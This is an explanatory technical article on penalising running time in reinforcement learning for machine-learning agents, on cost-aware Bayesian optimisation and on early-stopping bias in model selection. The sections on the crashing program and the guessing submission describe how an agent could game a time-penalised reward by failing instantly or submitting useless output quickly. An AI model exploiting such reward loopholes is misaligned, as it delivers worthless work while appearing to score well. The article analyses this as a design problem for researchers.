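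Judging by scores on other tests, the agent was probably not converging on the best ideas as its proposals became less varied. By round 300, only 38% to 49% of the improvement carried over to tests that the proposing model never saw. Some loss is natural, since those tests measure related but different skills, but a comparison with random choice provides stronger evidence. On the mathematics task, the ordinary loop improved its own score by 11.7 points, while changes drawn at random from the model's first proposals improved it by 5.6. Multiplying these gains by the shares that carried over gives about 4.4 and 4.1 points on the other tests, so most of the loop's lead disappeared.

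He and colleagues then favoured rare types of change and rejected proposals that closely resembled recently accepted ones. On average across the four tasks, the share of the improvement that carried over rose from 44% to 71%, while the loop kept 98.6% of the gain on its own score. They measured how varied the changes were but not how difficult, so it is unclear whether the added variety included more ambitious ideas or just a wider range of simple ones.

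## When speed is part of the goal

Whether a preference for fast programs is a fault depends on the goal. An agent that settles for a held-out score of 0.64 when it could have reached 0.67 has done badly if only the score matters, but it may have done the right thing if every second counts. Tian and Yang include a penalty for time in the goal itself. Their method deliberately adds a preference for speed, whereas the duration-aware gradient is meant to remove one.

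### The reward rate

Their goal is the reward rate, which is total reward divided by the total time spent earning it:

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $r$ is the reward for a program and $\delta$ is its execution time. The idea is much older than language models and comes from the theory of semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take varying amounts of time.

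If one program for the pizza task scores 0.64 in 1 second and another scores 0.67 in 60 seconds, the slow program's held-out score is 0.03 higher, but the fast program's reward rate is about 57 times higher (0.64 per second versus 0.011). These calculations don't come from the paper. An agent that always writes the fast program is therefore making a slight mistake if the goal is held-out score, but by far the better choice if the goal is reward rate.

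The rate is measured over all of the agent's work, so the best choice on one task isn't always the program with the highest rate on that task. One of the simulations by Tian and Yang includes an action that earns a reward of 1.8 in 2 seconds and another that earns 1 in 1 second. The faster action has the higher rate, but the slower one earns an extra 0.8 for its extra second. The best achievable rate across all situations in these simulations is below 0.8 per second, so the best policy takes the slower action.

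### Charging each program for its time

A ratio of two averages is awkward to maximise directly. Reward-rate Policy Gradient (RPG), the method that Tian and Yang propose, uses a standard trick and charges each program for the time it used:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

The relative reward $\tilde{r}$ is the program's reward minus its execution time multiplied by $\hat{\rho}$, an estimate of the reward rate per second. The subtracted term estimates the reward the agent could have earned by spending the same time elsewhere.

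The price decides which of the two pizza programs wins:

| Price per second | 0.64 in 1 second | 0.67 in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| 0.0005 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 0.001 | 0.639 | 0.610 |
| 0.01 | 0.630 | 0.070 |

The two tie when the time penalty is about 0.0005 per second, which adds up to 0.03 over the 59 extra seconds. That rate amounts to 1.8 per hour, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

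RPG derives its penalty per second from the rewards the agent earns. If the penalty starts at zero, the slow program scores higher, and an agent that writes it earns 0.011 per second. That rate becomes the new penalty, which reduces the slow program's relative reward to zero and leaves the fast program's at about 0.63, so the agent switches. It now earns 0.64 per second, and when the penalty rises to match, the slow program's relative reward falls to about −38. Mathematicians call this procedure Dinkelbach iteration, and it ends at the best achievable reward per second. In this example, that rate is more than a thousand times the penalty at which the two programs tie.

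In the MLE-bench experiments, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent writes 128 programs, and a sandbox runs them and records each one's score and execution time.
2. The system adds them to a store of up to 1,280 earlier programs.
3. An estimator fits a probability distribution to the accumulated rewards and times, giving old data rapidly less weight. It draws 1,000 possible reward rates from this distribution and takes the 95th percentile as the price.
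4. The system subtracts the charge for time from every program's reward, and PPO trains the agent on the result.
5. The 128 stored programs with the highest relative reward go into the next round's prompts, and the agent has to improve on them.

The third step is new. György and colleagues' 2007 method finds the best rate by searching through every possible policy, which is infeasible when an action can be any program. Tian and Yang instead estimate the rate of a greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best given the current value placed on time. In simulations with up to 160 actions, their method did about as well as the older one or better.

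The RPG paper also proves that the price is close to the best achievable rate if each estimate is accurate enough. But this guarantee weakens as execution times spread out. In the MLE-bench runs, times range from 0.1 seconds, the lowest value the system records, to a limit of 600 seconds on most tasks. With a spread of 6,000 to 1, an estimate that is off by 1% makes the lower bound negative, so the proof no longer rules out a price that is far too low. The case for using RPG in practice therefore rests on the experiments.

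### The program that crashes at once

Penalizing running time creates a loophole, which Tian and Yang noticed and closed. If a failed program gets a reward of 0 minus the time penalty, its relative reward is $-\hat{\rho}\,\delta$, which is highest when the program crashes on its first line. If $\hat{\rho}$ equals the best achievable rate on a task, no kind of program averages more than zero after the penalty, so an immediate crash nearly ties with the best program and beats the others. If $\hat{\rho}$ is too high, which is quite possible when it is estimated as a 95th percentile, the crash beats every working program.

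A fixed penalty doesn't fully solve this. At a price of 0.64 per second, a program that scores 0.67 falls below −10 once it runs for about 17 seconds, so an agent would still do better to crash at once and take the −10. Tian and Yang therefore also charge every failure for the full time limit, however quickly it happened:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{failed}} = -10 - \hat{\rho}\,\delta_{\max}$$

No working program can run longer than $\delta_{\max}$, and none scores below zero in this set-up, so every working program now ranks above every failure.

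A penalty on running time also lowers the reward for failing, which strengthens the bias toward simple programs that rarely fail. Tian and Yang set a limit of 1,200 seconds on the pizza task, so at 0.01 per second, a failure charged for the full limit loses an extra 12 points. A quick program that scores 0.67 then ties with a perfectly reliable one that scores 0.62 if it fails 0.22% of the time, down from 0.47% without the penalty.

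The agent still has an incentive to write a program that submits guesses without training anything, because the submission is valid. Such a program scores 0.5 on the pizza task. If it finishes in 0.1 seconds, its score per second is 5, about eight times that of the program that scores 0.64. The 0.1-second minimum keeps this rate from growing without limit, but the guessing program's rate is still much higher.

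How strongly training pushes an agent toward fast solutions depends on the estimated penalty per unit of time, which Tian and Yang don't report for their runs. The penalty may be fairly low if the estimate counts failed programs at their full charged time, because failures raise the average time. On the pizza task, one failure in every twenty programs would add a minute to the average.

### What the experiments found

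Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has roughly four billion parameters, on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. They compared RPG with "vanilla RL", which uses the same model, prompts and time limits but rewards only the score. They ran each method three times per competition. RPG did 19.2% better on average, excluding the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements, which could have skewed the average.

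The measure takes time into account. At each step, 128 chains of self-improvement run, each revising an earlier program. Tian and Yang average the scores across the chains at a series of cumulative time budgets and compare the methods at the last one. A chain of fast programs fits more revisions into the same budget, so the measure favours the agent that RPG is designed to produce. That is fair for someone who wants good results soon, but it doesn't indicate which agent would find the better model if given all day, or which wrote the best single program. Yang and colleagues had reported the best of 128 programs, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

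The prompt also includes an instruction to keep running time and memory low by training on part of the rows, on fewer features, or both, "rather than the full data". Tian and Yang don't list this instruction among the differences between the two methods, so the baseline evidently received it too. The experiment therefore compares two agents that were both told to save time and memory, only one of which was penalised for its running time. An agent told to discard training data may also miss the higher scores that slow programs can reach.

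Each program had only two processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Several of the competitions involve classifying photographs or medical images, and ten minutes on two cores is little time to train a large image network. More ambitious solutions were often infeasible for both agents, so these tasks are poorly suited to testing whether a preference for speed does harm.

On the other hand, the gain probably doesn't come from repairing a timing bias. The programs wait in a queue and run 16 at a time, but the learner apparently uses all 128 results, so fast programs shouldn't have displaced slow ones in the baseline.

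In the published example, the pair of horror-story programs, the RPG agent wrote the 5-second logistic regression and the baseline wrote the slower boosted trees. The faster program also scored better, so an agent rewarded only for its score should have preferred it too, but the baseline had not found it. Penalizing time may have helped by steering the search toward simple programs, on a task where a simple program happened to be good. That would be useful, but the example involves no trade-off between speed and quality, so it doesn't show what happens when the two goals conflict.

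The second experiment uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The agent describes a change to an existing training script, and a larger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, writes the code. Tian and Yang report that RPG beat the baseline by 85.7% at the final time budget, measured by how far the loss fell below 3.28.

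This baseline was also rewarded for speed. Its reward was the negative of the running time, plus a bonus worth 20 seconds for every 0.001 of loss below the target. The experiment therefore compares two ways of rewarding speed and doesn't show whether to reward it at all. The percentage also refers to a small margin below the target. Both reward schemes give credit for at most 0.03, and an increase from 0.014 to 0.026 would count as an 85.7% improvement. Each method was run only twice, for ten training steps each time, so the evidence is weak.

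### Paid again for the same model

The main objection to a reward rate is that it counts the same result again each time the agent repeats it. In an hour, an agent can run the fast pizza program 3,600 times for a total reward of 2,304, or the slow program 60 times for a total of about 40. But an engineer keeps only the best model. After the hour, the best model from the fast program scores 0.64, the same as after the first second, while the best from the slow program scores 0.67.

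Maximizing reward per hour makes sense when every repetition is worth something, as it is for a courier paid by the delivery. In a machine learning competition, building the same mediocre model a hundred times is no use. Objectives that reward the best of several attempts suit this work better, although they usually ignore time.

RPG partly counters the pressure toward speed with a one-time bonus of 0.5 for a program that beats every score in the store. The corresponding program in the baseline gets the same bonus. The bonus offsets 1,000 seconds of running time when the penalty is 0.0005 per second, but less than one second when the penalty is 0.64 per second.

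Speed matters during a search because each program revises an earlier one, and faster programs allow more revisions. This is a good argument for rewarding progress per second, but the reward in RPG is mostly the score itself, so an agent that resubmits a 0.64 program with a renamed variable still receives 0.64.

### Where zero is set

A reward rate also depends on which score counts as zero. In ordinary policy-gradient training this hardly matters, because subtracting the same amount from every score lowers the expected reward equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. With a rate, the same subtraction costs a fast program far more per second than a slow one. The table gives the reward per second for three pizza programs under three conventions:

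| Score that counts as zero | Guessing, 0.50 in 0.1 seconds | 0.64 in 1 second | 0.67 in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.64 | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 0.64 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.0005 |

A different program wins under each convention, although the programs and their scores stay the same. Setting zero at the score of random guessing is natural for AUC and removes the reward for doing nothing. Setting it at the best score so far rewards only improvement, and the slow program wins.

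Tian and Yang define the reward in two ways. On 15 of the competitions, the reward is the score itself, so on the pizza task zero means an AUC of 0 and guessing earns half of the maximum. On the other 7, where lower scores are better, the reward is the submission's position on the human leaderboard, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so a useless submission earns almost nothing. The pressure toward quick and poor programs should therefore be much weaker on those 7 tasks, for reasons unrelated to how much anyone values time.

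For NanoGPT, the reward is zero at a loss of 10, which is close to the loss of an untrained model, so a script that stopped training early would keep most of its reward and save a lot of time. An extra reward of 5 for reaching the target counters this. The bonus is left out of the rate estimate so that it doesn't increase how much reward a second is worth. This is a reasonable fix for a contest with a known target, but most machine learning tasks don't have one.

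### The same question in Bayesian optimisation

Researchers who tune the settings of models faced this problem long before language models could write programs. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for such tuning. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, and this model predicts the score of untried settings along with the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule then picks the next trial. The classic rule is expected improvement:

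$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(f(x) - y^{+},\, 0\right)\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown score of settings $x$ and $y^{+}$ is the best score so far. A trial that is certain to repeat an old result has an expected improvement of zero, so the rule doesn't pay twice for the same model.

Expected improvement ignores that some trials take much longer than others. The usual correction divides the expected improvement by the trial's cost, which gives expected improvement per second when the cost is time. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) traces this rule to 2012 work by Snoek and colleagues, and *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) calls it the most popular rule of its kind. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) still uses it and describes the result as a "rate-of-return problem".

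Even when only improvement is rewarded, measuring it per second favors short trials. Suppose a 1-second trial is expected to add 0.001 to the best score and a 60-second trial is expected to add 0.03. The agent chooses the short trial because it adds 0.001 per second, compared with 0.0005 for the long one. The agent may keep choosing short trials as their gains shrink, and its budget may run low before it tries the long one.

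*Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) proves that for any factor, however large, there is a problem on which the best possible strategy beats improvement per unit cost by more than that factor. In one of the paper's examples, the rule spends its first two trials in a region where trials are quick but the best value is unlikely to be. The theorem also covers plain expected improvement, which likewise looks only one step ahead and can waste the budget on trials that take far too long. Ignoring time is therefore no safer in general than dividing by it. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show how often either rule fails on ordinary problems.

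One correction gives running time less weight as the search goes on. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) observes that most of a typical search space is fast to evaluate. Its algorithm, CArBO, starts with a set of fast trials and then takes the remaining budget into account. According to *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a survey, CArBO gives differences in running time less weight as the search continues. *Pareto-efficient Acquisition Functions for Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the effect as fast evaluations coming before slow ones. One way to reduce the weight is to divide each trial's expected improvement by its running time raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0 as the budget runs out. If a 1-second trial has an expected improvement of 0.001 and a 60-second trial has one of 0.01, the choice switches to the slow trial when the power drops below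 about 0.56.

This schedule makes sense for an MLE agent too. Quick programs are useful at the start because they show whether the data load correctly and which inputs matter. Near the end of a 24-hour attempt, the agent has no other use for the time it would save, so it can run one program for the last three hours without giving anything up. RPG has no such schedule, since it aims at a long-run rate and its penalty for time used doesn't depend on how much of the budget is left.

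The other correction drops the ratio. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* points out that dividing by cost, as the popular rule does, doesn't make a search take fewer risks when trials cost more, even though one would expect it to. This is because doubling the cost of every trial leaves their order the same. The paper instead uses the Gittins index, which gives each possible trial a threshold $g$ such that the expected improvement over $g$ equals the trial's cost. The search prefers trials with high thresholds.

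Suppose each second of running time subtracts 0.0002 from the score, and a 60-second program has an even chance of scoring 0.70 or 0.60. The deduction for the run is 0.012. The threshold is 0.676, because with that as the best score so far, the expected improvement is half of the distance to 0.70, which is also 0.012. The program is worth running if the best score so far is 0.64, but not if it is 0.68. Unlike a reward rate, this rule also determines when to stop.

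### When to charge for time

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* works mainly with a goal that adds the cost of all trials to the shortfall of the best result. Written as a reward for an MLE agent, it becomes

$$\max_j r_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_j \delta_j$$

The agent receives a single reward, for its best program, minus a penalty for the time taken by every program it runs. The user sets the penalty per unit of time, $\lambda$, which does not depend on the agent's past rewards. Adding a constant to the reward no longer changes the agent's choice, because it shifts every possible outcome by the same amount.

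For most single modelling tasks, a second of running time is worth very little in score. If computing costs 2 dollars an hour and an extra 0.01 of AUC is worth 100 dollars, then the slow pizza program's extra 0.03 is worth 150 hours of running time. Each second is worth about 0.00000006 of AUC, roughly ten million times less than the 0.64 implied by a reward rate in the two-program example. An agent that gives up 0.03 to save a minute therefore loses 300 dollars of value to save about 3 cents of computing. The experiments by Yang and colleagues are closer to this case, since the agent was judged by its best score and had no reason to save time.

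Maximizing reward per unit of time is the right goal when each result is valuable by itself and the work never runs out. An example is a company that fits a separate model for each of a million customers, where a minute saved on one model can be used on the next. A useless model should still score zero, or the agent may learn to deliver useless models quickly. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun also justify penalizing time, but their rules already define the score, so a separate reward rate adds little to the definition of success.

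Researchers may also want to penalise the time an agent takes because training is expensive. The penalty then reflects their own computing costs during training, but the agent keeps the resulting habits when it works for users with different budgets. Stating the penalty or the time budget in the prompt, and varying it during training, would let the agent learn to save time when asked without learning to hurry in general. Tian and Yang gave every prompt the same instruction to be efficient, so their agent had no opportunity to learn the difference.

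## Why an early score can pick the wrong model

Penalising running time is one way to save compute. Another is to stop every training run early and judge the model by its score at that point. This shortcut is appealing when training an agent on slow machine learning tasks, because the agent needs thousands of scores. People who tune models have used it for much longer, and their experiments show when it works.

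A truncated run is a training run stopped early. Its score, called an early metric, is used in place of the score the full run would reach. An early metric ranks two models wrongly if their learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training, cross after the cut-off.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose two models have these errors after $t$ passes over the training data:

$$e_A(t) = 0.30 + \frac{0.50}{t}, \qquad e_B(t) = 0.20 + \frac{1.00}{t}$$

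| Passes | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Someone who stops both runs after two passes will choose A, which is the worse model from the fifth pass onwards. Repeating the short runs with other random seeds doesn't help, because that only averages out luck, and A really is better after two passes.

For curves of the form $a + b/t$, there is a limit to how much such a mistake can cost. The curves cross at

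$$t^{*} = \frac{b_B - b_A}{a_A - a_B}$$

so the crossing time multiplied by the final gap always equals $b_B - b_A$, which is 0.50 here. A late crossing therefore means a small final gap. With a cut-off at two passes, the wrong choice can cost up to 0.25 in final error, and with a cut-off at 20 passes it can cost at most 0.025. Real curves often break this rule, because the way people train neural networks can produce a large drop in error near the end.

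### Why the early leader falls behind

The best understood cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied algorithms that tune the learning rate by checking the loss after a certain number of updates, called the horizon. These algorithms repeat the check thousands of times, so researchers kept the horizon short. Wu and colleagues found that a short horizon makes the algorithms choose learning rates that are far too small, an effect they named short-horizon bias.

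They explain it with a noisy quadratic problem, in which the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left(\theta_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the parameter's distance from its best value in direction $i$, $h_i$ is how steeply the loss curves in that direction, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise. In a steep direction, the parameter soon gets close to its best value, but noise keeps moving it around that value. A lower learning rate reduces this movement, which cuts the loss immediately. In a shallow direction, the parameter is still far from its best value, and a lower learning rate slows its approach.

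A new calculation for a version with two directions shows the trade-off. The curvature is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the shallow one, and the noise variance is $1/h_i$, as in the paper. The table gives the loss above the minimum, which starts at 0.5 in the steep direction and 1.0 in the shallow one.

| Updates | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 1 | Rate of 1, then 0.1 after update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
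| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 110 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The best plan is to keep the learning rate high for most of the run and lower it at the end, even though a low rate looks best after ten updates.

Wu and colleagues ran 250 updates on a problem with 1,000 directions. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a greedy schedule, which minimised the loss one update ahead, reached 63.86. The greedy schedule was optimal when they removed the noise. They also proved that, without momentum, it is optimal if the curvature is the same in every direction. The bias therefore needs both noise and uneven curvature, and training a neural network usually involves both.

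The researchers found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They chose one schedule to minimise the loss after 100 updates and another to minimise it after 20,000, then trained with each for 20,000 updates. The first schedule's final training loss was more than 1,000 times higher, though the error rates differed much less. In another test, a tuner that looked five steps ahead adjusted the learning rate during training. It quickly cut the rate to almost nothing and did much worse than a hand-tuned fixed rate.

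Training runs usually lower the learning rate on a schedule, so a run that lowers it late can look poor until then. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a popular picture of the loss landscape as a valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the slopes while moving downstream. When the rate falls, the model sinks to the river and the loss drops quickly, revealing progress that was hidden before. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares a schedule that finishes its decay after 2,600 steps with one that takes 4,080, the full length of the run. The faster decay led clearly in the early and middle part of training, and the slower one gradually caught up. The comparison used one random seed.

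The benefits of regularisation can also appear late in training. Regularisation restrains a model to keep training stable or help the model generalise. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. According to *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025), the learning rate mainly determines the shape of the loss curve early in language model training, while the loss later depends mostly on an effective learning rate, which combines the learning rate with weight decay. A short run may therefore reveal little about which weight decay is best.

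Larger models are at a further disadvantage when the cut-off is a time limit, because each pass takes longer. Suppose model B from the first example takes four times as long per pass as A. The curves then cross only when A has completed 35 passes, instead of five, so a time limit that seems generous for the small model can end training well before the large one overtakes it.

### Optimisers that change places

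Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared 11 optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and varied the training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter.

Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Early in training, the curves also exaggerated the differences between optimisers, and in one example changing the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off too soon. They therefore recommend comparing only the models saved at the end of training.

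A team following this advice still has to decide how long the full run should be. Muon, a recent optimiser, did best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of text, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount. A team that completed its short runs properly could still choose Muon for a long project in which Soap would do better.

An optimiser's advantage can also shrink as models grow. The best optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A trend fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at seven billion parameters, though Wen and colleagues didn't train a model of that size to check.

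Some changes of ranking come from poor tuning rather than crossing curves. Small tuning errors were enough to flip the order of optimisers, even at the end of training. Researchers need to check that each candidate had a suitable learning rate before they attribute a change of ranking to the cut-off.

### How often curves cross

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) counts how often one model overtakes another in nine populations of image classifiers. It uses Kendall's tau to compare the ranking at each stage with the final ranking. Tau is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

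One population consisted of 192 networks of different widths, trained for 100 passes over the data (epochs). Tau fell from 0.814 at epoch 10 to 0.551 at epoch 50. If there were no ties, about 91% of pairs were in their final order at epoch 10, but only about 78% were at epoch 50. Waiting longer therefore made the ranking worse for a while. Networks of different widths clearly changed places in the ranking, but these figures don't show whether the wider ones improved more slowly at first.

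Many crossings are harmless because the two networks that swap places are nearly tied. In a population of 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seed, Städeli and colleagues counted the crossings in which the two networks were at least two percentage points apart both before and after. They found 23,817 between the first two checkpoints, 74 in the next interval, then one, then none. Networks continued to swap places after that, but they were nearly tied.

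To measure the effect of crossings, the researchers replayed the recorded runs and repeatedly dropped the networks with the lowest current accuracy. In six populations of ordinary convolutional networks, the best remaining network was on average 0.5 points less accurate than the best in the population. In the other three, which contained vision transformers and networks of different widths, the gap was 6.4 points.

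People often shorten a run by using fewer examples, so learning curves can also plot error against the amount of training data. These curves cross as well. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that two image models, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, swapped ranks when the training set grew from 24 to 240 images.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for a wide range of algorithms. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, about 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that at some point the error rose with more data or the improvement sped up instead of slowing down. Chance alone could account for up to 5%. The rate was 1.9% for gradient boosting, 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 28% for simple neural networks.

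Even perfectly regular curves can cross, as those of models A and B do in the first example, so these percentages don't measure how often curves cross. Yan and colleagues therefore also compared five algorithms whose curves rarely cross with five whose curves often do. Selecting by early scores nearly always found the best or second-best algorithm in the first group, but less often in the second.

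### How well small runs predict large ones

Language model developers often shrink the model as well as the training run when they compare options. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as models with one billion parameters. The researchers trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds.

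Scores from models with 150 million parameters predicted the correct order for about 80% of the pairs of datasets. Training each of these models took roughly 2% of the compute of a large one, because the smaller models were also trained on less text. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were still in the wrong order. Many of these mistakes may matter little. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings change most easily when scores are close together or the test is noisy. Magnusson and colleagues likewise found better predictions on tests with widely spread scores and little variation between runs.

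*DataDecide* also found that unfinished runs predicted the ranking as well as finished runs that used the same compute. This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' warning about intermediate checkpoints. A likely explanation is that models of the same size in *DataDecide* shared an optimiser and a learning rate schedule, so an early comparison measured them all at the same stage. Wen and colleagues compared different optimisers, which can respond differently when the learning rate falls.

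The settings of small training runs can matter as much as their size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested three kinds of small language model. The correlation between their rankings of datasets and a large model's ranking was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three at much lower learning rates.

A fixed cut-off can also work for one model and fail for another. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examined the settings for a method that trains language models on people's preferences between answers. For the models with three and eight billion parameters, the setting in the lead after about 20% of the run went on to win. For the one-billion-parameter model, this early check came at step 400, but the eventual winner didn't take the lead until step 1,400.

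### Dropping most candidates early

Despite these problems, early scores save so much compute that a search using them often beats one that trains every model fully. The basic algorithm, successive halving, trains many candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats until one is left.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which each round keeps the best third of the candidates. The algorithm trains 81 candidates for one pass, the best 27 for three passes, the best nine for nine passes, the best three for 27 and the last one for 81. Each of the five rounds uses 81 passes, so the total is 405, or 297 if the survivors continue from where they stopped. Training all 81 candidates fully would take 6,561 passes.

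Successive halving works if a candidate that is far behind at a check would not have won later. Li and colleagues describe this with an envelope, a limit on how far a model's current loss can be from its final loss, which narrows as training continues. Two models are safe to compare once each model's loss has come within a certain distance of its final value, equal to half the gap between the two final losses. In the first example the final gap is 0.10, so both errors must be within 0.05 of their final values. Model B takes 20 passes to get that close, although the ranking is already right after five. In practice nobody knows the envelope in advance, so nobody knows when the first check is safe.

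Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times, with the first check at a different point each time:

| First check after | Candidates at the start | Candidates left after each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 81 | 27, 9, 3, 1 |
| 3 passes | 27 | 9, 3, 1 |
| 9 passes | 9 | 3, 1 |
| 27 passes | 6 | 2 |
| 81 passes | 5 | None dropped early |

Model B trails model A at the first check in the top two rows and leads it in the others. Hyperband can therefore find slow starters like B, but it tries far fewer candidates in the rows where slow starters would survive the first check.

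Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three image datasets, giving each search method enough compute to train 50 networks fully. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. On two of the datasets, the best method was the version with the earliest first check, run alone, so early scores were a good guide there.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for early scores. The researchers sampled 200 settings for a simple neural network, trained each for a fixed number of epochs, and then fully trained only the best three. A single epoch was often enough to find a model about as good as the best. Successive halving and predicting the rest of the learning curve added little or nothing.

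Keeping three candidates lowers the risk of discarding the best model, because the early score only has to place it in the top three rather than first. If A and B are both in the top three after the first epoch, the full runs will show that B is better.

Wide differences in quality between candidates don't necessarily make the bad ones easy to spot from early scores. Städeli and colleagues found that early pruning did the most harm in their three mixed populations, where final accuracies were widely spread. Egele and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, so their result may not carry over to other kinds of model.

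### Predicting the rest of the curve

One remedy is to estimate where each curve will end. In the first example, the errors after two and four passes are enough to work out both formulas. After four passes, A still has the lower error, 0.425 against B's 0.45, but the formulas correctly predict final errors of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B.

Measurement noise makes the final error much harder to predict. The prediction is twice the error at four passes minus the error at two, which magnifies the noise. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03, the predicted gap between the models has a standard deviation of about 0.095, nearly as large as the true gap of 0.10. A real curve may also depart from the formula. Yan and colleagues found that the typical fitting error of a standard formula was more than ten times larger for irregular curves than for regular ones.

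Städeli and colleagues compared several ways of predicting final accuracy in their three mixed populations:

| Candidates ranked by | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.4 |
| A formula fitted to the curve so far | 6.9 |
| A neural network trained on earlier accuracy curves | 2.5 |
| Boosted trees trained on earlier accuracy and loss curves | 0.5 |
| The same, with statistics of the network's parameters | 0.2 |

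The fitted formula did no better than the current accuracy, while predictors trained on completed runs removed most of the loss. But those runs came from the same population as the test runs, and a team working with a new kind of model would have no comparable runs to train on. The parameter statistics may also have helped by revealing a network's width. In the six ordinary populations, where the choice of model mattered little, no predictor gained more than 0.13 points.

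Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from small models to large ones by fitting a trend across model sizes. For the same compute, none led to better decisions about which dataset to use than ranking the datasets at a single small size.

### Comparing at equal points of the schedule

If the difference between two runs comes from a learning rate that hasn't fallen yet, researchers can briefly lower the rate before measuring. In the two-direction example, the run with the high rate trails after ten updates, at 1.32 to the other run's 1.06 (lower is better). If it then makes ten more updates at the low rate, it leads by 0.89 to 0.99. Wu and colleagues saw the same reversal in their larger problem, where the comparison favoured higher learning rates after they added 50 updates with a falling learning rate to each short run.

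Researchers can skip the learning-rate decay when comparing some choices. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different lengths of warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. It ranked them just before the rate began to fall and again after 5,000 updates of decay. The order mostly stayed the same, and where it changed, longer warm-ups ranked higher after decay. The test used one model size and one random seed.

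It isn't always clear at which points in training two models should be compared. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied weight decay for a short period and then removed it. For a model with 405 million parameters, starting this period 20% of the way through training gave a lower final loss than starting it immediately. But the immediate start was better when both models were compared after the same number of updates since the weight decay stopped. Both comparisons are fair in some sense, so the choice depends on whether the user cares about total training or training since the weight decay stopped.

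### Keeping some slow starters

A search can also protect models that start slowly by keeping some that are behind. Hyperband does this by delaying the first check for some groups of candidates and training one group fully regardless of early scores. In the example with 81 passes, all five rows take 1,701 passes, about four times as many as the top row alone. In a test on handwritten digits, averaged over 70 trials, Hyperband did nearly as well as the best single row, which nobody could have identified in advance.

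Dropping fewer candidates at each check has a similar effect. Städeli and colleagues found that, among the 192 networks, a learned predictor clearly beat a fitted formula when each check kept between 10% and 75% of the networks. Keeping 90% removed most of that advantage but also saved less compute.

### Unbiased estimates from truncated runs

The last remedy corrects the average instead of each score. A random draw decides which runs continue to the end, and the improvement in those runs counts extra to make up for the runs that stopped. If a run continues from pass 2 to pass 20 with probability $p$, the estimate of its final error is

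$$\hat{e} = e(2) + \frac{c}{p}\,\bigl(e(20) - e(2)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the run continued and 0 if it stopped. The average of $\hat{e}$ is exactly $e(20)$, even if the curves cross.

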